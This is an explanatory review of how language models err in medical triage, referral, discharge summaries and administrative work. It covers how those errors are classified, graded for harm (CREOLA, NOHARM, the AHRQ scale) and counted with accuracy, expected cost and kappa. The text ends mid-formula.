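# Language models in triage, referral, discharge and administrative care: how they fail and how the failures are measured

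## What the four tasks are and why their risks differ from diagnosis

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program that learns from a large body of text and answers in text. Hospitals, clinics and the public now use these models for the work that surrounds a medical diagnosis, including triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), referral (sending a patient on to another service), discharge (ending a hospital stay) and related administrative work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

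A diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a patient, while triage, referral, discharge and administrative tasks determine what happens to the patient next or produce a record that someone else will act on. Errors in these tasks cause harm in different ways, and different people can notice them.

### The four tasks

Triage sorts patients by acuity, or how urgently they need care. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1 (immediate) to level 5 (non-urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) lists four questions for the nurse to answer. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention gets level 1, and one with a high-risk presentation gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of hospital resources the visit will require, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids.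 Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5, so these levels are partly a forecast of workload. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs, which can move a patient who seemed stable to a more urgent level.

The triage level affects how soon and where a patient is treated. According to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, staff see the most urgent patients within minutes and often send the least urgent to a separate, faster stream. Level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70 percent of the total, face long waits.

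A person at home instead needs a disposition, meaning advice on where to go and how soon. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used a four-level disposition scale to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The levels are monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. On either scale, under-triage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. The reference standard, against which researchers score the answer, may be the judgement of a panel of physicians or what later happened to the patient.

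Referral means deciding whether to send the patient on, to whom, and how soon. A family doctor who sees a growing mole decides that the patient needs a dermatologist and marks the letter urgent. The timing can be wrong even when the other two choices are right. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated all 100 emergencies, but it marked 77 of them "refer today" when the right answer was "refer now". A score that counts only patients wrongly sent home would include none of these 77 errors.

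Discharge involves a decision and two documents. When a woman recovering from pneumonia is well enough to leave hospital, the choice to send her home is a disposition like any other. Her family doctor receives a summary with a request for a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks, and she takes home a sheet listing her tablets and the symptoms she should return for. A model can draft both documents.

Administrative work covers messages, billing codes, requests for an insurer's authorisation, and bookings. A typical item is a patient's message asking for a repeat prescription. If she mentions in the last line that she has felt dizzy since starting the new tablets, the clerical task also involves a triage decision, and the person or model sorting the inbox has to notice this.

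### What separates them from diagnosis

A doctor can keep several possible diagnoses open and revise them as results come in, but a disposition commits the patient to a course of action immediately, usually on less information. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, describe emergency triage as an initial prioritisation under time pressure, distinct from the final diagnosis. The most likely cause is a poor guide to urgency because a less likely one may be far more dangerous. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), models given the same neurological symptoms tended to name idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure in the skull without an evident cause) for young women, and they lowered the urgency to match. For men, they named a more general pressure problem and advised going to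 the emergency department. The condition is more common in young women, so the guess was reasonable, but the disposition was wrong because those symptoms call for urgent evaluation whatever the cause.

Under-triage and over-triage also harm different people. An under-triaged patient can miss treatment that only works early. Over-triage leaves the patient with unnecessary tests and a bill, and makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally, whereas trauma systems set a stricter limit on under-triage. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, by Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, gives the limits as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

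Over-triage affects other patients because capacity is shared. A patient wrongly assigned level 2 takes a bed that someone else needed, whereas a false diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't change the next patient's diagnosis. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) makes this point to argue that over-triage is not harmless caution. Crowding also distorts the levels. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to set a patient's level by the number of free beds, which is a misuse of the scale.

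A patient wrongly classed as "not urgent" can also miss the check that would have exposed the error. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Among those with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited 46.1 minutes for a chest scan to be ordered, against 37.2 minutes for correctly triaged ones, and spent about an hour longer in the department. Among heart attack patients, the differences were less than a minute. All the departments followed a protocol under which triage nurses arranged a rapid electrocardiogram, and Sax and colleagues think this probably overrode the triage level. The dissection patients had no equivalent safeguard, and neither does someone whom a chatbot has told to stay at home or whose message,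 in Basu's example, waits unseen in an inbox.

Errors in documents escape notice for another reason. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that is missing from the generated text. If a fluent discharge summary leaves out that a blood thinner was stopped, the family doctor reading it sees no sign of the omission and would have to open the hospital chart to find out. A misstated fact is at least visible, so a reader who knows the patient may question it. Both kinds of error can spread from one document to the next. The next clinician copies the medication list into a new letter, a coder works from the letter, and after a few such steps several documents agree because they share a source.

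The right answer also depends in part on local rules. The ESI handbook tells nurses to learn their own institution's policies alongside it. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model chose the correct disposition in 47% of test cases without help, 50% with web search, and 90% when given the text of the relevant triage guideline. Five expert triage nurses scored 94.4% on a subset of 50 cases. Most of the unaided model's errors were over-triage, and much of what looked like weak clinical judgement came from lacking the protocol. Referral criteria and insurers' authorisation rules also vary from place to place, and a model cannot work them out from medical knowledge alone.

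### One patient, four tasks

Suppose a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes feels very thirsty and sick on a Saturday evening. He has diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. He describes his symptoms to a chatbot, which advises him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. No professional has seen the exchange, so only he and perhaps a flatmate could still catch the error. They would most likely do so because he got worse.

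He goes to the emergency department anyway. If the nurse there gives him level 3 when he needed level 2, he waits too long, but staff can measure his blood sugar, repeat his vital signs and correct the level while he is there.

Two days later he is ready to go home on a higher dose of insulin. A model drafts the discharge summary and leaves out the change. The hospital doctor who signs it has treated him, so she can catch the omission if she checks the draft against the chart and doesn't just read it for sense. After she signs, the error is less likely to be caught, because the family doctor sees a letter that looks complete. If the patient's instruction sheet gives the new dose, he or a pharmacist might notice that it disagrees with the summary, but if the model wrote the sheet from the faulty summary, the two documents will match.

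The hospital also asks a diabetes clinic to see him within two weeks. Software that sorts the clinic's letters marks the request as routine, which means a three-month wait. A nurse who reads every incoming letter would correct the mistake. If the nurse reads only the letters marked urgent, it would be caught only if his family doctor noticed that no appointment had arrived.

In the paperwork that follows, a billing code records the patient's diabetes as type 2 instead of type 1. The insurer may then refuse to pay for his glucose sensor, and the mistake is discovered when someone complains. If the insurer doesn't refuse, the wrong code stays in his record for the next triage nurse or model to read.

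In nearly every case, the person who could catch the error had information that did not come from the model, such as a blood test, a memory of the patient or the original letter. A reviewer who has only the model's output can check little beyond whether it reads well.

### A right diagnosis with a wrong disposition

A real chatbot has made a mistake like the one in that story. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written cases of a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis and collected 32 answers. Five recommended care within 24 to 48 hours rather than the emergency department. One of the five, printed in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, described the findings as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still gave that advice. Others cited normal potassium and the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring.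 All five errors came from cases that included laboratory results. When given only the symptoms, the tool recommended the emergency department every time.

The test required a single letter as the answer and allowed no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that this format produced much of the under-triage that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later tested three small open models and found that one did worse when forced to answer with a letter, while the other two scored higher. The ketoacidosis answers show that a model can name the disease and still choose the wrong triage level, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

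Other tests show the same separation across more cases. Bean and colleagues gave three models the full text of ten medical scenarios, with these results:

| Model | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at deciding what to do. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in tests that follow a patient over time. How models ranked on recognising evidence correlated only weakly with how they ranked on choosing the next action (0.37, where 1 would be identical order).

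Scoring rules account for part of such gaps. Bean and colleagues gave credit for any one condition on a list of acceptable ones, but for only one of five dispositions. Gaber and colleagues tested models on 2,000 real emergency cases. Given symptoms and vital signs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.1% of cases but matched the recorded ESI level exactly in only 64.4%. When the researchers also accepted a level one step too urgent, except where the true level was 1, the triage figure rose to 82.4%, about the same as the diagnosis figure.

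Lenient marking cannot explain everything. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The classifier separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly (98.2% on a measure of ranking), while the model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. Ranking and detection are different quantities, so the gap between the two figures means little, but the model's internal activity plainly contained information about hazards that its written answers missed. In cancer care, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its decision ignored it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model.

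Newer models can nearly close the gap. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 44 of 50 high-risk responses and gave an acceptable triage level in 42. It under-triaged four. Even so, a high score on diagnosis or a licensing examination is still weak evidence about triage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that models perform worst on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms, and accurate triage matters most in atypical emergencies.

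### How often nurses mistriage

These figures should be compared with human triage, which is itself far from perfect. The largest study of human triage, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It used patient records to judge each triage level against the care that followed. For example, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if staff later had to give a critical intervention, and a level 2 or 3 patient counted as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resource.

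By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low partly because most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill, so nurses can't under-triage them by much. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention, so they missed about a third. That third is a better comparison than 3.3% for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 52% of its answers to emergency cases, because the 3.3% covers all visits. The comparison is still loose, since the nurse study used real patients and their outcomes and the ChatGPT Health study used four written emergency cases.

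Hindsight also exaggerates nurses' errors, because some patients deteriorate after triage and a level that was sensible at the time is then counted as wrong. Sax and colleagues suggest that about two-thirds of the under-triage they found may have had little clinical importance.

The rates vary by hospital and by patient. Under-triage differed threefold between the 21 hospitals and over-triage 2.5-fold. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients after adjustment. In a companion study of more than a million children's visits, MDedge reported that nurses triaged 34.1% correctly, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* gives an under-triage rate of 23.6% for the ESI in a single setting, seven times the figure in the main Californian study. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency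 Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care of adults under 65 at the same ESI level. The Californian studies all concern version 4 of the scale. The Emergency Nurses Association released version 5 in 2023, partly to help nurses recognise level 2 patients more accurately.

### Harmless errors and the cost of delay

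Some clinicians and managers would object that all this makes routine work sound more dangerous than it is. Many administrative errors, such as a clumsy reply to a patient's message, harm nobody. A mistyped billing code usually leads to a rejected claim and then a corrected one. Requiring a person to check every line also takes time they could spend seeing patients.

Unaided human work also harms patients when it is slow. Sax and colleagues cite research linking long emergency department waits with higher mortality. They also cite estimates that some aortic dissections kill between 0.5% and 2% of patients per hour after symptoms begin. A referral letter that sits unread for three weeks because no one has had time for it is not counted as an error, though it affects the patient in the same way as a referral wrongly marked "routine". Basu criticises automated triage but accepts that a service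 with limited capacity has to sort patients somehow, and that otherwise it would serve whoever arrived first or complained loudest.

The objection is right that a model should be compared with the nurse, the backlog and the waiting list that patients have now, but its claim that administrative errors are safe as a class is weaker. The message about a repeat prescription was clerical except for its last line, and the wrong diabetes code became harmful once somebody relied on it. Speed helps only if staff spend the time saved on patients rather than on checking drafts. Scale also counts against the model, because a model that misreads one kind of case will tend to misread it at every clinic that uses it, whereas nurses at different hospitals make different mistakes.

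## How errors are classified and graded for harm

Before measuring how often a model makes errors, researchers have to decide what counts as an error and how much worse one error is than another. They classify errors in urgency advice by how far the advice is from the correct level and whether it is too high or too low. They classify errors in generated documents by how the text differs from the patient's record. Some studies also grade each error for the harm it could do. Each scheme is designed for a particular task, so different studies can label the same mistake differently.

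### Errors in urgency advice

Under-triage and over-triage describe only the direction of an error. Telling a man with a collapsed lung to see a doctor today is less dangerous than telling him to book a routine appointment, though both are under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* therefore also measures distance, on a five-level scale:

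1. emergency care now
2. a doctor the same day
3. a doctor within 24 to 72 hours
4. a routine appointment
5. care at home

Under-triage is severe when the advice is two or more levels less urgent than the reference standard, or when it recommends delayed or routine care for an emergency. Across 150 respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave seven under-triaged answers, two of them severe. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 14, five of them severe, and Grok 4.1 gave 20, eight of them severe.

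How many levels an answer is from the correct one depends on how finely the designers divide the scale. Some ChatGPT Health answers advised a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was one level too low on the four-level scale that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. The respiratory scale has a same-day level between that advice and the correct level, so the same answers would be two levels too low and would count as severe.

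Many cases have more than one defensible answer. For these, the respiratory study's expert panel set a range of acceptable urgency levels. The least urgent level in the range was the lowest safe one, and an answer counted as under-triage only if it fell below that level. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the panel's preferred level in 116 of the 150 answers and chose another level in the acceptable range in 17 more. Accepting the whole range, rather than only exact matches, halves the number of failures from 34 to 17. The panel set the ranges before any model answered, so nobody could widen them afterwards to excuse a plausible mistake.

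Some answers explain an illness well but never tell the patient when or where to seek care. The respiratory study put these in a separate category, which held two answers from ChatGPT-5.5, three from Gemini and six from Grok. Counting them as under-triage would assume that the patient stays at home, while leaving them out would make the model's results look better than they are. Reviewers also ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient did not have. For example, they did not count "Go to the emergency department if your lips turn blue" as an emergency referral if the patient's lips were a normal colour.

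That sentence is an example of safety-netting, telling patients which changes should make them seek more urgent help. Reviewers graded it as complete, partial or absent, separately from the triage level, because a patient can get the right level and still not know what to do if things get worse. Of the 100 questions that called for safety-netting, ChatGPT-5.5 gave it completely in 88, Gemini in 79 and Grok in 70. Safety messages can also come from the software around a model, such as a crisis banner that should appear when a user mentions suicide. A missing banner is an error even when the model's answer is sound.

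### Errors in generated text

The most common scheme for documents classifies errors as inaccuracies, omissions or hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) applied it to summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The study counted a false statement as an inaccuracy if the source contained a correct version of it, and as a hallucination if it did not. One summary reported a positive result on an eye-movement test for dizziness when the doctor's note recorded a negative one, which is an inaccuracy. Another included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the note never mentioned, which is a hallucination.

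An omission is harder to define, because a summary has to leave out most of the record. GPT-4 typically reduced notes of about 800 words to about 235. Williams and colleagues counted a missing fact as an omission if the reviewer thought it was relevant enough to include, so the count depends partly on what the reviewer thinks a summary should include.

The hallucination category also mixes errors of very different importance. The most common kind in GPT-4's summaries, with 15 instances, was a guess at words the researchers' software had removed from the notes to protect patients' identities. A hospital using the model on complete notes would not see this error. Another seven were instructions about when to return to the emergency department, which may have been sensible but had no basis in the note. Both kinds count towards the same total as an invented specialist appointment.

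Other studies classify errors differently. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, on newborns in intensive care, sorts them into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* uses "fabrication" for statements that the record contradicts as well as those with no source, so the category would include some of what Williams and colleagues call inaccuracies. Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, adds a category for irrelevant information, meaning true details that do not belong in the section.

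### The CREOLA framework

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes CREOLA, a platform on which clinicians label errors in model-written notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, and their first experiments used prompts from the company's product. In each of 18 experiments, they used GPT-4 to write notes from 25 consultation transcripts, mostly of mock family-doctor visits, which gave 450 notes.

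Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

CREOLA has no separate category for inaccuracies. It divides hallucinations into four types:

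- **Fabrication:** the note contains information that the transcript does not (82 sentences).
- **Negation:** the note denies a clinically relevant fact (56).
- **Contextual:** the note mixes up unrelated topics (33).
- **Causality:** the note gives a cause for a condition that nobody in the consultation gave (20).

It sorts omissions by what is missing: details of the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan. The overall results were:

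| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm if nobody corrects them. That is reasonable given the percentages, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checked drafts only for invented statements would miss most of the major errors.

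The 1.47% figure looks low partly because it is a percentage of sentences rather than notes. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained a hallucination; if some notes had several, the share was lower. Williams and colleagues counted by document and found at least one hallucination in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, so performance in the two studies may have been fairly similar. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in units probably explain some of that range.

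The CREOLA rates also average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, and the team judged the method too error-prone to pursue. Of the two best set-ups, one had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions.

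### Grading the harm

Counting major errors does not distinguish a wasted appointment from a death. For a finer grade, Williams and colleagues adapted a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The original records harm that a patient actually suffered, and the adapted version grades what an error could cause:

| Score | Potential harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
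| 2 | Need for additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

GPT-4's errors had a mean score of 0.57, and only three scored 4 or more. The worst, which scored 6, was a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two, which scored 4 each, were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement.

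The mean harm score can be low even when one error is dangerous. If one of twelve errors is potentially fatal and the rest are harmless, the mean is 0.58, about the same as when half the errors cause slight inconvenience and the other half are harmless. The full definitions of levels 4 and 5 overlap, since both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* gives each whole narrative a score from 0 to 7, which can reflect the combined harm of several small errors.

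CREOLA grades risk by combining an error's consequence with its likelihood, as makers of medical devices do. Consequence depends partly on how many patients the error affects, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". "Major" has a different meaning in the table of CREOLA results. Likelihood is how often an error appears in a batch of notes, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and does not include the chance that the error then hurts someone. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* instead grades errors with a modified version of the World Health Organization's patient-safety classification.

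### Harm by commission and by omission in NOHARM

A model that advises a patient or doctor can do harm by recommending something dangerous (commission) or by failing to recommend something necessary (omission). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that measures both. They prepared 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 written consultations in which family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice. They changed details to protect patients' privacy, and wrote 1,000 variants of the cases to test whether irrelevant changes affected a model's answers.

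The researchers then asked eight models for good and bad ways to handle each case, and reduced the suggestions to 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. A model should recommend actions rated 7 to 9, and leaving one out counts as harm by omission. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 counts as harm by commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm grade.

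Severity depends on how far a rating is from the middle of the scale. Ratings of 1 and 9 mean severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 3 and 7 mild. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe, and otherwise it drops to moderate. In the overall score, mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so a weight of 24 doesn't mean that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

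Wu and colleagues tested 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, yet it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only errors of commission.

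*IatroBench* (2026) scores harms of commission and omission separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 out of a maximum of 3 for commission, but 1.13 for omission. On commission alone, it would have ranked as the safest of the six models tested.

Wu and colleagues describe the NOHARM results as indicators for a selected set of cases, and the percentages are not rates of injury. The grading software was strict and often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting.

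### One discharge note under several schemes

An invented case shows how the schemes differ. A 74-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. Her doctors stop the apixaban and write in the chart that she should not restart it until a clinic has reviewed her in two weeks. A model then drafts a discharge note that describes the ulcer but does not mention apixaban. The draft also asks the family doctor to arrange an abdominal CT scan in six weeks, which nobody at the hospital suggested.

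| Scheme | Stopped apixaban left out | Invented scan |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Omission | Hallucination |
| *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* | Omission | Unsupported assertion |
| CREOLA | Major omission | Fabrication, probably major |
| Adapted AHRQ scale | Up to 7 | About 1 |
| NOHARM | Severe harm by omission, if all three raters agree | Harm by commission, or no harm |

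The first two schemes count one error of each type and weight them equally. CREOLA may grade both as major, because an extra scan changes the patient's management. The AHRQ scale separates them clearly. The apixaban error scores 7, because the family doctor might renew the drug and the woman could bleed to death. The scan error scores 1, because the scan would take up her morning and expose her to a dose of radiation. Averaging the two scores gives 4, "potential for permanent harm", which describes neither error.

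NOHARM grades advice, so a reviewer would have to turn the note into actions, such as "keep apixaban stopped until the clinic review". If two physicians rated that action 9 and the third rated it 8, the omission would drop from severe to moderate and its weight from 24 to 8. The raters consider only medical harm to the patient, so they would not count the cost of the scan or the slot it takes from someone else. They might well rate the scan in the uncertain range, which would give it no harm grade and only a one-third weighting in the overall score.

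The schemes would disagree more if the draft had listed apixaban among her current medicines. Under Williams and colleagues' rule, this would be an inaccuracy, because the chart contains the correct information. It would be a contradiction under the newborn study's scheme and a hallucination under CREOLA, which has no other category for false statements. The same error would therefore raise the model's hallucination rate in one study but not in another, although the danger to the patient would be the same.

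### Disagreement between reviewers

Clinicians often disagree about whether an item is an error. Deschepper asked 31 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, to check the same 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters. The median agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers agreed least on the medication section, where the apixaban error would fall.

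Training and detailed instructions seem to help raters agree. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, two respiratory physicians first practised on 70 answers and worked from a written standard for each question. Their kappa was 0.82 for safety scores and 0.91 for major safety errors. This shows that they applied the standard in the same way, not that the standard was right. Williams and colleagues had only one physician score harm, so they could not measure disagreement between raters.

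In NOHARM, physicians' ratings were "concordant" for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that specialists usually agreed on whether to do something, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful a mistake would be. Requiring unanimity for "severe" prevents one alarmed rater from setting the grade alone, but it also downgrades real dangers that one rater underestimates.

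Replacing the reviewers with models does not remove the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models gave almost unrelated scores to the same material (agreement was about 0.04, where 1 is perfect). NOHARM's automatic grader did much better, agreeing with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78). Its task was easier because the physicians had already decided how harmful each action was, and it only had to find which actions an answer contained.

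### Likelihood, severity and what happens next

A score for potential harm combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, and reviewers may combine them differently even if they agree on the facts. One might give the missing apixaban instruction a 7 because the patient could die, while another might give it a 3 because the family doctor would probably phone the hospital first. NOHARM's scale has a related problem, because a single number expresses both how clearly an action is right and how much harm would follow from leaving it out. This makes it unclear how to score an action that is obviously correct but trivial.

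Separating the two would take several estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model drops this kind of instruction from 4% of the notes where it matters, that 30% of those omissions go uncaught, and that 5% of the patients affected then have a serious bleed. The risk is 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 6 in 10,000 such notes. CREOLA's likelihood rating covers only the first of these numbers. Halving the second, by having a pharmacist check every medication list, would protect patients as much as halving the first, but the model's error rate would not change.

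Few studies of medical summaries grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. Williams and colleagues could assess only potential harm, because the summaries they graded came from old records and never reached a patient. To know the effect of the missing apixaban instruction, a researcher would need to record whether the signing doctor restored it, whether the family doctor renewed the prescription, and whether the woman bled. None of the coding schemes above has a field for any of these.

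## How to count errors that are rare and unequal in cost

A harm grade describes a single error. To compare two systems or decide whether one is safe enough to use, researchers have to combine thousands of right and wrong answers into a few numbers. Few cases are emergencies, but missing one is much worse than sending a healthy person to hospital. Accuracy, the most familiar statistic, doesn't adjust for either fact.

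### Accuracy

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people contact an advice line, and 200 of them have an emergency. Two systems select whom to send to the emergency department. Sensitivity is the share of people with an emergency whom a system sends there, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not send.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |
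| Emergencies missed | 10 | 80 |
| False escalations | 1,960 | 196 |
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 97.2% |

B is far more accurate but misses eight times as many emergencies. Accuracy here depends almost entirely on specificity, because 98% of callers have no emergency. Telling every caller to stay at home would be 98% accurate, which is higher than both.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them. At the third, which covers health, researchers preferred a measure of how well a system ranks patients by risk. Ranking matters, but this measure does not show how many emergencies a system misses once someone has chosen a cut-off.

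### Expected cost

Expected cost gives each kind of error its own weight. If one missed emergency is as bad as *r* false escalations, then:

average cost per patient = (*r* × missed emergencies + false escalations) ÷ number of patients

Without the division, A's weighted error total is 10*r* + 1,960 and B's is 80*r* + 196. The two are equal when *r* is 25.2, so A is better if a missed emergency is more than about 25 times as bad as a false escalation. Accuracy weights both errors equally, which is the same as setting *r* to 1.

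Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends comparing each system with the best one that ignores the patient and always gives the same answer. For the advice line, the total costs are:

| Cost ratio *r* | System A | System B | Send nobody | Send everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,060 | 996 | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| 25 | 2,210 | 2,196 | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| 50 | 2,460 | 4,196 | 10,000 | 9,800 |
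| 200 | 3,960 | 16,196 | 40,000 | 9,800 |

At a ratio of 10, A is slightly worse than sending nobody. At 200, B is worse than sending everyone.

The result also depends on how common emergencies are, and they are usually far more common in test sets than in real services. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 written cases, half of them emergencies. With that mix, A would beat B at any ratio above about 0.5. If only 0.2% of callers had an emergency, A would beat B only at ratios above about 257. Ferrer's version of the formula accounts for this by taking the error rates from the test and the share of emergencies from the place where the system will be used.

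A system that estimates the probability *p* of an emergency also needs a cut-off for escalating. Escalating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because the escalation is wasted if there is no emergency, and not escalating has an expected cost of *r* × *p*. Escalating has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this rule to the allocation of donated kidneys. If *r* is 25, the system should escalate anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 3.8%. Medical papers often report net benefit instead, which is the number of emergencies caught minus 1/*r* times the number of false escalations, all divided by the number of patients. It ranks systems in the same order as expected cost.

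Both measures assume that the harms from errors add up, so the last false escalation does as much harm as the first. This assumption fails when places are limited. Suppose the emergency department can see only 400 of the people sent to it, in order of arrival. System A sends 2,150 people, so only about 35 of its 190 true emergencies get a place. System B sends 316, so all 120 of its true emergencies are seen. When the number of places is fixed, Flores and colleagues recommend measures such as the share of true emergencies among the highest-ranked patients.

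### Weighted kappa

Triage scales have more than two levels, and researchers often summarise agreement on them with weighted kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for agreement by chance, but it penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance:

κ = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (*k* − 1)²

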